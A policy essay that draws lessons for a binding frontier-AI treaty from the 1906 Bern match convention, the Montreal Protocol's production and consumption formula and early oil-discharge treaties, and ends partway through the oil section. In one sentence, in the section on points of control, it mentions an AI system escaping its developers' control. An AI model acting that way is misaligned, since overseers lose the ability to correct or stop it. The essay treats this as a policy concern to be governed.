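# Designing binding treaties on frontier AI from national regulation

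## How a national rule becomes a treaty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Several governments already regulate these models at home, and some politicians, religious leaders and researchers also want a binding treaty between states. Pope Francis and the Elders, a group of former politicians, had both called for one by mid-2024, but Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, observed that such calls lacked detailed proposals on what to control.

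Many treaties took their rules from laws that one or more states had already tried at home. A national model is a law in force in one state or bloc that negotiators can copy, adapt or defend. Whether current AI laws could serve as national models depends partly on how earlier ones became treaty rules. It also depends on whether negotiators regulate a product or the way people make it, a choice that negotiators in other fields have faced. Both questions come up in a small, largely forgotten treaty about matches.

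### The match convention of 1906

Nineteenth-century manufacturers tipped matches with white (or yellow) phosphorus so that they would light on any rough surface. The workers who mixed the paste, dipped the splints and packed the boxes breathed the fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their fingers. In some workers the phosphorus reached the jaw, and physicians thought it usually entered through a decayed tooth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the bone slowly died. Surgeons often had to remove the whole jaw. Workers called the disease, phosphorus necrosis, "phossy jaw". Estimates of its death rate vary widely. Fischer, in a modern medical summary, gives a mortality as high as 40 per cent, while Thomas Oliver, who investigated the trade for the British government in the 1890s, estimated that 80 per cent of patients recovered.

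Governments first tried to make match factories safer. They ordered ventilation, separate rooms for each process, mouthwash, dental inspections and, in Belgium, a ceiling of 8 per cent on the phosphorus in the match paste. John B. Andrews, an American campaigner for labour laws, reviewed the results country by country in a study published by the US Bureau of Labor (1910). Conditions had improved, but workers still developed phosphorus poisoning. Denmark had strict rules from 1866, yet investigators there found a disproportionate number of cases in a factory that obeyed all of them.

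Finland gave up on precautions and banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872. Denmark followed in 1874. The Danish government reasoned that employers would resent more precautions, whereas a ban would only require them to use a different process in the same building. It also had figures showing that strike-anywhere matches had started 291 fires in ten years and that more than half of poisonings involved match heads. Danes switched to safety matches, which light only on a prepared surface, and Andrews knew of no case of the disease in Denmark in the 35 years after the ban.

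Switzerland tried the same thing with a ban that took effect in January 1881, but the public protested at the poor quality of the matches still on sale, and the government repealed the law in 1882. The Swiss lacked a good substitute. The French found one in phosphorus sesquisulphide, which makes a strike-anywhere match without causing the disease. The French state owned the match monopoly, so it had to compensate sick workers. According to Andrews, this cost pushed officials to look for the substitute and to ban white phosphorus in 1897. The publisher of *Phossy jaw and the French match workers* (1989), a history of the episode, dates the ban to 1898 and describes it as a victory for organised labour. Both explanations may well be right, since an employer has to pay for an illness sooner when workers can press their claims. Switzerland banned white phosphorus again in 1898, and the Netherlands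 banned it in 1901.

Exporting countries were harder to persuade. The International Association for Labour Legislation, a reform body that held its founding assembly at Basel in 1901, targeted them. It deliberately kept its list of subjects short and included matches. In 1903 it published reports on dangerous trades, in which the match trade featured prominently. In 1905 it sent the governments of the main industrial countries two memorials asking for a conference. The conference met at Bern in 1906, and on 26 September Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a convention promising to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of matches containing white phosphorus.

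### The American tax

The United States had refused to sign, according to *Progressive Ideas*, a chapter in the US Department of Labor's history of workplace safety. American manufacturers said that modern factories had almost eliminated the disease. Federal agents visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories in 1908 and 1909 and found 16 cases. Andrews then visited the homes of workers from just three of those factories and found 82.

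No manufacturer could afford to switch to non-poisonous matches alone, even though one company president estimated that they cost less than 5 per cent more to make. His firm had sold such a match a few years before, but dropped it because customers did not know of the danger and would not pay the difference.

Like the manufacturers, the American states did not want to act first, since a state that banned the matches alone could lose its factories to a neighbouring state. Congress could not impose a national ban on making them, because under the reading of the Constitution that then prevailed it had no power over manufacture within a state. Cushman (1919), in *Studies in the Police Power of the National Government*, remarked that the resulting law made little sense to an ordinary citizen, since Congress could suppress the sale of adulterated food but could not prohibit child labour.

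Congress could, however, tax and control foreign trade. The US Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) used both powers. It taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unsaleable. Makers had to register their factories, post a bond, number their packages and work under the supervision of revenue officers, and anyone who cheated on the tax could forfeit the factory. The Act also banned imports of white phosphorus matches from January 1913 and exports from January 1914, but the tax on domestic sales did not begin until January 1915. This gave American producers two years of protection from imports before the tax applied to them. The Diamond Match Company gave up its exclusive rights under the American patent on the substitute.

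The United States used a tax to reach nearly the same result as the Bern parties without joining them. The tax had a less secure legal basis, though. When Congress later tried to end child labour with a similar tax, the Supreme Court struck it down.

### Product rules, production rules and visible harm

The Danish law of 1874 both banned a product and regulated how factories operated, a distinction that recurs throughout this subject. One section prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of matches with ordinary phosphorus. A neighbouring section required factories working with red phosphorus and potassium chlorate to keep the two in well-separated rooms.

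A product rule governs what people may sell, release or use, however it was made. The Danish import and sales bans are product rules. A production rule governs how, where or in what quantity people may make a thing. The requirements for separate rooms, ventilation, mouthwash and a dentist are production rules. A ban on manufacture is also a production rule, but the Bern ban is defined by the product. It forbids making matches that contain a certain substance, so an inspector can apply it by examining the match.

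A rule about what a match may contain did more for factory workers than decades of rules about factory conditions, even though the harm lay almost entirely in production. It worked because the phosphorus that poisoned the workers remained in the match head, so a chemist could test for it in a match from anywhere in the world without visiting the factory. A product rule would not work against a dangerous process that leaves no such trace in the finished article.

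A product rule at home can leave factories free to make the same product for export. Swedes could not buy poisonous matches, but Swedish factories went on making them for export, some to the United States. In the states that joined, the Bern ban on manufacture covered matches made for export too.

Phossy jaw is also a very clear case of visible harm, meaning harm that the public can see and trace to its cause without specialist measurement. Charles Dickens wrote about the disease in 1852, according to the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Phossy jaw and the matchgirls*. London match workers struck in 1888, and in June 1898 The Daily Chronicle named a victim, Cornelius Lean. Andrews's study included photographs of swollen and misshapen faces.

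Even so, people had to search for the victims. An Austrian physician concluded in 1907 that most cases in his country stayed unknown despite a legal duty to report them. A German inspector complained that employers, poor-law doctors and the patients themselves all hid the disease. Andrews met a physician in a match town who was treating a serious case without knowing what kind of phosphorus the factory used, and a factory forewoman who blamed sulphur. Campaigners could point to visible injuries that nobody could dispute, but until somebody counted the cases, manufacturers could go on calling the disease a thing of the past.

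### From signature to domestic law

The Bern convention is short enough for a reader to follow every step by which a treaty becomes binding. The English text in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909) has six articles.

A government first signs the treaty, which settles the text and signals that it intends to go further. If the treaty provides for ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and a government usually seeks its parliament's approval beforehand. A state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union, that has consented in this way is called a party. The Bern signatories had until 31 December 1908 to deposit their ratifications with the Swiss government, which kept the records. A state that did not sign at the start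 can join later by accession.

A treaty's duties apply from its entry into force, which can come much later than consent. The Bern negotiators gave signatories three years from the close of the deposit period and latecomers five years from the day they joined, which left factories time to convert. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, shows that six of the seven signatories ratified in time and were bound from 1 January 1912. Italy ratified late, in July 1910, and had until July 1915. A party could not withdraw in the first five years, and after that had to give a year's notice.

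The next step is domestic implementing law, because a treaty like this one binds governments and leaves them to bind everyone else. A Danish match maker, for example, paid his fine under the Danish act. Domestic law can also come before a country joins the treaty. Britain kept its delegates from signing in 1906, for reasons that Herbert Gladstone, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons were too long for an answer and would follow in papers (Hansard 1906). New cases were still appearing under Britain's own strict factory rules, and in December 1908 Parliament unanimously passed a ban. The government acceded to the convention on the 28th of that month. The British ban applied from January 1910, almost four years before the treaty obliged Britain to have one.

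Domestic law matters at least as much for AI, because private companies develop nearly all of the most powerful models. Baker says a treaty could either have states promise to legislate or impose duties on companies directly, which is rare in international law. In either case, he expects states to remain the main enforcers.

The convention was weak on verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. Each party had to send the others its laws on the subject and its reports on how it applied them, but nobody had a right to inspect a foreign factory. This was probably good enough for a product that a chemist could test at the border.

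The Bern convention banned one substance, on one set of dates, in a single document. Where states agree that a problem exists but disagree on what to do about it, they often start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so a state can join the framework and stay out of the part that costs money. The ozone treaties began with a general convention in 1985, followed by the Montreal Protocol two years later, and there are proposals to do the same for AI. A framework brings in more states early, but the protocols may never be concluded, or the states that matter most may not join them.

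### Four routes from national law to treaty

National bans on white phosphorus matches existed for 34 years before the treaty, so a successful national law is clearly not enough; someone must also want the rule abroad. National rules commonly become treaties by four routes, and the history of the match treaty provides some evidence on each, though of very uneven quality.

A regulated industry may want its foreign rivals bound by the same rules. Belgian manufacturers disliked their factory rules so much that by 1895 they favoured a ban on white phosphorus, provided that other countries adopted one too. Leading makers in Bohemia had long wanted to stop using it but held back because of competition, above all from Japan. In the United States, the patent holder offered in writing to share the substitute on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus, and two other large firms said they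 would gladly follow a uniform law. Andrews, who reported these offers, was campaigning for such a law and had every reason to stress the industry's goodwill. But it is plausible that a firm that must bear a cost anyway would want its competitors to bear it too. Industry support may not move a government quickly, however, as Belgium did not accede to the treaty until December 1922.

Alternatively, a country with a large market can threaten to act alone. Exporters that depend on that market will have to meet its standard, and their governments may then prefer a common rule that they helped to write. The closest example in the match trade is the American import ban. From 1913, every shipment of matches to the United States needed a certificate from the government of the country of origin that it contained no white phosphorus, so foreign officials were helping to enforce an American law. Sweden,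 which had sold white phosphorus matches to America, joined the convention in 1920, and Japan joined in 1921. However, the ban came after the treaty, and a world war came between the ban and those accessions, so the dates are very weak evidence that the ban brought about a common rule.

On the third route, campaigners promote a tested law abroad. The association at Basel did this with governments, and Andrews then did it with Congress, where his best evidence was Denmark, which had a full ban, no ruined industry and no cases. Campaigners can use a law's record over decades to answer objections that they could not answer with a draft. A failed law can also help their opponents, and the Swiss repeal of 1882 must have been just as useful to them until the sesquisulphide match removed the complaint about quality.

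Finally, officials copy one another. Copying leaves fewer traces than campaigns or threats, but the paperwork survives. The British inquiry of 1899 printed the match regulations of Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Hungary, and the US Bureau of Labor reprinted them from the British volume a decade later. The Basel association published new labour laws four times a year in three languages. Luxembourg signed the convention without having a single match factory. Copying became more institutional after the First World War. The International Labour Conference of 1919 recommended that all members of the new International Labour Organization join the convention, and *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924), in the New Zealand Herald, reported that 13 more countries had done so by 1924, among them China, India and Japan. Finland, where the bans began, had been part of the Russian Empire in 1906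 and joined only in 1921.

### Where a rule can take hold of AI

Matches have one purpose, and from the 1890s a harmless version was available at nearly the same price. AI has many uses across many industries, most of them legitimate, and replacing a single ingredient would not make it safe. A treaty would therefore have to regulate something other than an ingredient. Baker, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, identified three places where binding rules might apply: the industrial inputs, the development of the systems, and their uses. Development is best divided into training and release, which raise different problems. This gives four points, in the order a developer reaches them: inputs, training, release and use.

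The first is chips and data centres. Training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips, and Baker considers computing power the most workable input to control, ahead of data and algorithms. Few companies make these chips, and officials can count, track and withhold them. A treaty could also deny chips to states that have not joined, through a trade restriction called a non-party trade measure. All of these controls are production rules.

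Rules on training are also production rules. States could require a developer to notify other parties before a large training run, to wait for approval, or to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Small models pose little danger, so these duties would need a cut-off. One option is a training compute threshold, an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the duties apply. The threshold would need regular revision as the technology changes.

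A release regime can combine production rules and product rules. Baker describes one in which developers must test their systems against agreed safety measures and may not release those that fail. The duty to test is a production rule because it governs what happens before a system leaves the company. The ban on releasing a model that can do some specified dangerous thing is a product rule, and applies regardless of how the developer built the model. A regime could include either rule without the other, but a release ban without required tests would depend on someone other than the developer discovering what the model can do.

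The last point is use, where the rules are product rules. The European Union's AI Act bans certain applications, including social scoring, and Baker treats it as the natural model for an international list of forbidden uses. Such a list is simple and states can add to it, but while it addresses people's misuse of AI, it does much less about a system that malfunctions or escapes its developers' control while doing something legal.

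When Baker wrote in 2024, there were already national precedents for both ends of this chain, with the EU's law covering uses of AI and American export controls covering chips. He looked to arms control instead for a precedent on the stage in between, the development of AI models.

The comparison with matches is also weakest in the middle. White phosphorus stayed in the match, so a rule about the product could protect the workers who made it. A finished model carries no comparable trace of how it was made. Its size allows a rough estimate of the computation used to train it, but nothing in its files proves how long the training ran, what precautions the developer took or which tests it skipped. A developer can also use a model without releasing it. A treaty that covered only release would leave this in-house use unregulated, much as Sweden's ban on home sales left its export factories running.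 To check training, inspectors would have to examine the chips, the data centres and the company's own records, so they would need a right of entry, which nobody at Bern thought necessary.

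## Ozone: product bans, production caps and the Montreal Protocol

When governments began to negotiate over the ozone layer in the 1980s, they had two kinds of national law in mind, whereas the governments that signed the match convention had all had the same kind in mind. The United States had banned a product, while the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had capped production. There were also no victims to photograph, and the case for a treaty rested on a chemical theory.

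Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer coolant for refrigerators. CFCs are stable and barely toxic, and by mid-century companies used them in air conditioners, plastic foams and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability lets CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where they break up and destroy ozone. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet-B radiation, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

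### An American ban and a European cap

In the mid-1970s, more than half the CFCs used in the United States went into spray cans. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFCs as propellants, and the CPSC agreed to act. In March 1978, the CPSC, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays. The CPSC expected the order to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans Americans bought each year.

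The US ban on CFCs in most aerosols took effect in three steps, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Chemical makers had to stop producing CFCs for these products from 15 October 1978. Companies could not manufacture the aerosols from 15 December or ship them across state lines from 15 April 1979, although shops could sell their existing stock. The ban exempted some inhalers, contraceptive foams, insecticides and sprays for aircraft maintenance.

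The ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of American CFC consumption, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), a later set of rules. But companies could still use CFCs for everything else, and they used more and more in refrigeration, foams and solvents. By 1985 American use was higher than it had been before 1974.

The European Community began by limiting production capacity. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to ensure that their industries did not increase their capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types. Member states also had to cut the use of both in aerosol cans by at least 30 per cent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. Neither requirement was demanding, since aerosol use had already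 fallen by 28 per cent, according to Gill's *Lessons from Montréal*, a student paper that relies heavily on the memoir of the American negotiator Richard Benedick. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) show that output also fell, from about 326,000 tonnes in 1976 to 300,000 in 1981, so the limit on capacity did not restrict anyone.

Neither side was yet committed to promoting only its own policy abroad. At a meeting in Oslo in April 1980, Blum announced for EPA that the United States would propose holding its production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year (*Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, 1980). Later that month the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) recommended both policies, asking governments to reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to stop adding capacity (UNEP, 1985).

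### What each side asked of the other

Legal and technical experts began drafting a convention under UNEP in January 1982. By 1985 the United States was promoting its aerosol policy abroad with Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and others, which became known as the Toronto Group, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The European Community (1985) summarised the group's options in a negotiating paper. One would have limited aerosol use and exports to 20 per cent of their peak, and another would have banned them except for essential uses, both within six years. Neither option covered other uses or factory capacity. The Community wanted the world to adopt its cap on capacity instead.

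A ban on CFCs in aerosols would have cost the United States almost nothing, since American companies had already replaced them. European companies would have lost a large market and, according to Gill, warned that a ban on the American model would endanger tens of thousands of jobs. A cap on production capacity would have cost Europe almost nothing, because its factories had enough spare capacity to raise output for years. American producers, whose home market was growing again, would have had to stop expanding output once their plants were full, and countries with no CFC industry would have had to keep buying from existing producers.

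Each side could also argue, correctly, that the other's plan would not protect the ozone layer. The American figures showed that growth in other uses could offset the reductions from an aerosol ban, while a cap set above current output would allow emissions to rise until the idle plants were in use.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was therefore a framework convention without controls. States promised to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate" measures, which the convention did not specify. They continued to argue over one paragraph of an accompanying resolution about what they should do until they had a protocol. In UNEP's *Proposal by Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States* (1985), dated 20 March, the six countries wanted states to control their emissions "especially in aerosols". The next day's compromise, UNEP's *Revised Draft Resolution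 on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), mentioned aerosols only as an example and referred to "controls on production or use", which allowed both sides to continue what they were already doing.

### Law for a harm nobody could see

Two and a half years later governments agreed to halve CFC consumption. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the agreement the first global environmental treaty on a problem that was still theoretical. Nobody could find and count the people harmed, as campaigners against phossy jaw could, because a doctor cannot tell which skin cancers a thinner ozone layer has caused.

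Legislators had to rely on forecasts. Blum cited a US National Academy of Sciences forecast that emissions held at the 1977 level would most likely eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. The European Commission (1981) described the choice as one between preventing the effects predicted by "mathematical models" and protecting industry and jobs.

In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The discovery gave the public something to picture but did not settle the argument about causes. According to UNEP's record, its head, Mostafa Tolba, told a later negotiating session that scientists had appeared divided when the previous session ended. The Montreal Protocol's first scientific assessment identified chlorine as the main cause of the hole only in 1989, after the treaty was in force. It also reported winter losses of 3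 to 5 per cent over the northern hemisphere.

The negotiators had a calculated link between the tonnage of a chemical and the loss of ozone, but no proof of damage. Governments can limit tonnage by law and tighten the limits if later findings are worse.

American consumers began to avoid CFC aerosols before their government banned them. CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, the year before the ban. Consumers could act on an invisible harm because the products were easy to recognise and to replace, for example with roll-on deodorant. But they had little influence on other uses of CFCs, as the later growth in those uses shows, and European consumers were much less concerned. Consumer pressure therefore explains the American ban much better than it explains the Montreal Protocol.

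Environmental groups also sued EPA to compel stricter rules. Together, the suit, bills in Congress and state laws (Oregon had banned CFC aerosols in 1977) convinced American companies that more regulation was coming, though their separate effects are hard to distinguish. The companies then wanted their foreign competitors to face it too. In 1986 an alliance of about 500 firms, including DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, declared its support for international limits.

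The evidence suggests that the prospect of regulation led companies to develop substitutes for CFCs. DeSombre rejects the popular explanation that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had substitutes to sell. DuPont had developed other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for further CFC substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, during negotiations on the protocol. The industry alliance wrote that year that fully satisfactory alternatives would not become available "in the foreseeable future". In 1988, a year after the signing, DuPont and others announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses. Many later substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so nobody would have developed them without a guaranteed market. DuPont's skill in chemistry still mattered, because a company that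 expects to win the replacement market has less reason to fight a ban.

Europe was slower to support stricter controls. By December 1986, the European Community's negotiators accepted in *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986) that opinion was moving towards overall controls stricter than existing policies, and they proposed introducing them in stages.

### The formula

The treaty that followed, signed on 16 September 1987, appears in full in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988). It limits neither aerosols nor factory capacity. Each party must instead keep two annual totals below a ceiling:

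- Production is the amount made minus the amount destroyed by approved technologies.
- Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

A party multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and then adds up the results. The potential is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for the solvent CFC-113, and 10 for the fire-fighting gas halon-1301. The five CFCs form one group and the three halons another, and each group has its own ceiling.

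Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 30 of them and imports 20 tonnes of CFC-113. Its production is 100 × 1.0 = 100. The imports count as 20 × 0.8 = 16, so its consumption is 100 + 16 − 30 = 86. If it has to bring consumption down to 80, it can make less, import less or export more, and it can make these changes to any of the five CFCs. But exporting more does not lower its production total.

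The treaty needs to limit both production and consumption. If it limited only production, producing countries could supply their own customers first and leave importers to bear the cuts. If it limited only consumption, factories could keep making CFCs for export to countries outside the treaty.

The word "consumption" is a little misleading, as EPA explained in the Federal Register (1995), because the limit applies to new supply, not to use. Inspectors therefore don't have to monitor millions of refrigerators and hair salons. EPA could implement the treaty by dividing allowances among the companies that produced or imported CFCs in 1986 and letting them trade those allowances. CFCs already inside a manufactured product do not count, so a refrigerator can cross a border without changing either total.

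The Europeans got a limit on production, though it applied to actual output instead of capacity, and the Americans got real cuts. Neither side had to adopt the other's list of banned uses. The baseline was less favorable to the United States because all cuts were measured from 1986, so the 1978 aerosol ban earned no credit. A European country could meet much of its early cut by giving up spray cans, while American companies had to make theirs in refrigeration, foams and solvents.

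The original schedule for the CFCs, as percentages of 1986 levels, was:

| Year beginning | Consumption limit | Production limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | 110 |
| July 1993 | 80 | 90 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 65 |

Producers could use the margin in the right-hand column only to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party for efficiency. Halon consumption was to stay at the 1986 level from 1992. The final CFC cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided against it, so those who wanted delay had to organise a majority.

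The exemption for feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory turns entirely into other chemicals, was not in the 1987 text. Negotiators added it in London in 1990 by redefining production to subtract feedstock, as the amended text published by UNEP shows. If the country in the example turned 10 of its 100 tonnes into another chemical, its production would now be 90 tonnes and its consumption 76. The parties assumed that feedstock uses released very little. Feedstock use has since grown to about 1.5 million tonnes a year, and *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) argues that the resulting emissions are no longer negligible.

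### Bringing in other countries

Developing countries had done little to cause the problem and did not want to give up refrigeration. The Protocol let them delay each control by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person. They were not to exceed that level during the delay. In 1990 the parties added a fund to pay the extra cost of switching away from the chemicals. The Stimson Center credits the fund with helping to attract China. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

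States that stayed out of the protocol faced trade restrictions. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. If the 30 tonnes in the example went to a non-party, the country's calculated consumption would rise from 86 to 116 tonnes. The parties were also to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those products from non-parties.

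The parties were more cautious about products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113. They promised only to decide within five years whether a ban was feasible. A customs officer can test a spray can for CFCs, but the solvent is gone from a circuit board before the board reaches the border. A non-party that could show it fully complied with the controls could be exempted from the import bans, which helped the parties argue that the trade restrictions were meant to protect the ozone layer, not to punish outsiders.

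The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations, representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This protected the first to join from making cuts while most of the market stayed outside. Days before the signing, the United States had proposed a different condition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, it could have given a veto to any country producing at least 10 per cent of the world's CFCs, including Japan and the Soviet Union. Under the adopted rule, a country needed more than a third of world consumption to block the treaty alone. The EPA put the American share at 29 per cent in 1985.

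### Tightening the limits without new ratifications

Halving CFC consumption would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, but the negotiators had included a way to tighten the limits. Parties can adjust the cuts and the weights for chemicals already on the list. They must first seek consensus. If that failed, the 1987 rules let two-thirds of those voting decide, provided they represented at least half of the parties' consumption. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developed and developing countries.

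Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it and is considerably slower than an adjustment. In London in June 1990, the parties used an adjustment to replace the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991. The amendment agreed at the same meeting entered into force in 1992, and by September 1999 only 136 of the Protocol's 170 parties had joined it. A further adjustment in 1992 brought the CFC phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996.

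DeSombre finds it astonishing that scholars have not written more about this adjustment procedure. States rarely agree in advance to obey a rule that they may later vote against. They probably accepted it here because the adjustments could change only dates, quantities and weights for chemicals that every party had already agreed to control.

### Smuggling and the CFC-11 emissions

Parties report their own figures, and for years the main known form of cheating was smuggling. The United States taxed CFCs at a base rate that rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, multiplied by a factor for how much each chemical depletes ozone. Like the match tax of 1912, it made the harmful product uncompetitive, but car owners still wanted cheap coolant for their air conditioners. DeSombre reports that in some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods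 smuggled. Customs officers could not easily tell new CFCs from recycled ones, which remained legal, and developing countries could still legally make the chemicals that developed countries had banned.

A more serious violation came to light after 2010, when the worldwide phase-out of CFC-11 was supposed to be complete. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions from 2014 to 2016 had averaged about 67,000 tonnes a year, roughly 13,000 more than in 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so the increase suggested that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

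*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) describes how investigators found the source of the CFC-11 emissions. Atmospheric studies pointed to east Asia, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use by makers of polyurethane foam in China. A nationwide enforcement campaign followed, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to about 45,000 tonnes. Estimates of the extra CFC-11 released between 2012 and 2019 range from 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, and more remains trapped in the foam and will leak out.

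Official statistics could not have revealed the unreported production, because a government does not report what it does not know about or prefers not to mention. The parties were fortunate that the gas enters the atmosphere, which scientists anywhere can sample. But the network of monitoring stations has gaps, and people on the ground had to trace the gas from a region to a factory.

### What would work for frontier AI

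CFCs had many uses but few producers. The United States had five producers in 1978, and the Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 worldwide when concern about the ozone hole began. AI has many more uses, but its chips also come from few makers, so the case for a limit near the source is similar. The American aerosol ban shows the risk of regulating AI only through a list of forbidden applications, because uses left off the list can keep growing and may outgrow those the ban removed.

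The consumption formula could be adapted to chips. A state would weight each type of chip by its computing performance, then add production and imports and subtract exports. But chips last for years, so the parties would have to track the accumulated stock as well as each year's supply. Companies can also rent computing power in another country without anything passing through customs.

A bigger difficulty is finding an equivalent for the Protocol's weights, which reflect how much each chemical damages ozone. Scientists may revise their estimate of the damage a tonne of CFC-11 does, but the chemical does not change. As training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so any fixed threshold in FLOP becomes less strict over time. The Protocol's adjustment procedure is therefore the part most worth copying. It would let parties lower a training compute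 threshold by vote, within limits fixed in the treaty, without sending every revision back to national parliaments. Governments would give up more than they did at Montreal, though, because a lower threshold might suddenly apply to some of their most valuable companies.

A national ceiling on computing power is a poor fit for the danger from frontier AI. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total tonnage released, regardless of which factory made it, but a country could stay well within a computing ceiling and still devote most of its chips to training one very dangerous model. An AI treaty would therefore need limits on individual training runs, whether or not it also capped national totals. Limits on production also do less once a model exists, because copying it costs almost nothing.

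Trade measures against non-parties could work on chips as they did on CFCs, because a few countries control the supply and everyone else wants it. Applying them to goods or software made with the help of an unregulated model would be much harder, and the parties to the Protocol were already hesitant to apply them to circuit boards. An entry-into-force rule based on shares of computing power would protect early joiners, but if one or two states held most of that power, each would have a veto. Without such a rule, the treaty could enter into force without the states whose models it mainly concerns.

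The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries would be hard to copy in an AI treaty. Ozone loss was slow enough to allow it, but large language models have been commercial products for less than a decade. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, so the industry could sell them a different one. A developer told not to train a more capable model has no harmless replacement that does the same work. AI companies may still support a treaty so that their rivals face the same rules, but they would have less to gain from it than DuPont did.

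Verification would be the hardest part to reproduce. A secret training run leaves nothing in the air for foreign scientists to sample. CFC-11 emissions were rising in the years after 2012, but this became publicly known only in 2018. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden training run within months to stop it before the developer finished the model.

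## Oil pollution from ships: from discharge limits to tanker equipment

From 1954, governments limited the oil that tanker crews could pump into the sea. Discharges left little trace of who had made them, so for two decades governments rarely knew whether a particular crew had obeyed. In the 1970s they also began to regulate the ships' equipment, which inspectors could check in port.

An empty tanker rides too high in the water, so crews used to fill some of the cargo tanks with seawater as ballast. They cleaned other tanks with jets of seawater. Both jobs mixed water with the oil left on the tank walls, commonly 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the cargo. The cheapest way to get rid of the mixture was to pump it overboard before the next port. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers*, a mid-1970s study for the US Congress, estimated these discharges at about a million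 tons a year, compared with 200,000 tons from accidents. The office warned that the larger figure was extrapolated from the records of certain fleets.

The oil killed seabirds and washed up on beaches, sometimes far from where a ship had released it. People could see the harm but could seldom trace it to a ship, whereas campaigners had traced phossy jaw to particular factories.

### Limits on what went overboard

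Britain wanted to restrict oil discharges throughout the ocean. Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and other states thought regulation unnecessary or bad for their shipping. Their compromise was the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil of 1954, which applied only within 50 miles of a coast, where a discharge could contain no more than 100 parts of oil per million parts of water. A British amendment of 1962 extended the limit to new tankers wherever they sailed. The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), which succeeded the 1954 convention, describes it as the first multilateral treaty with the main aim of protecting the environment.

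The political scientist Ronald Mitchell writes in *Regime design matters* (1994) that oil companies feared governments would next demand expensive equipment. Shell therefore promoted a procedure called load on top. The crew collects the oily water in one tank, waits for the oil to float, drains the water from beneath it and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. This saved oil and needed no new equipment, but the drained water normally exceeded the limit of 100 parts per million of oil. Governments changed the limit in 1969 at the companies' request.

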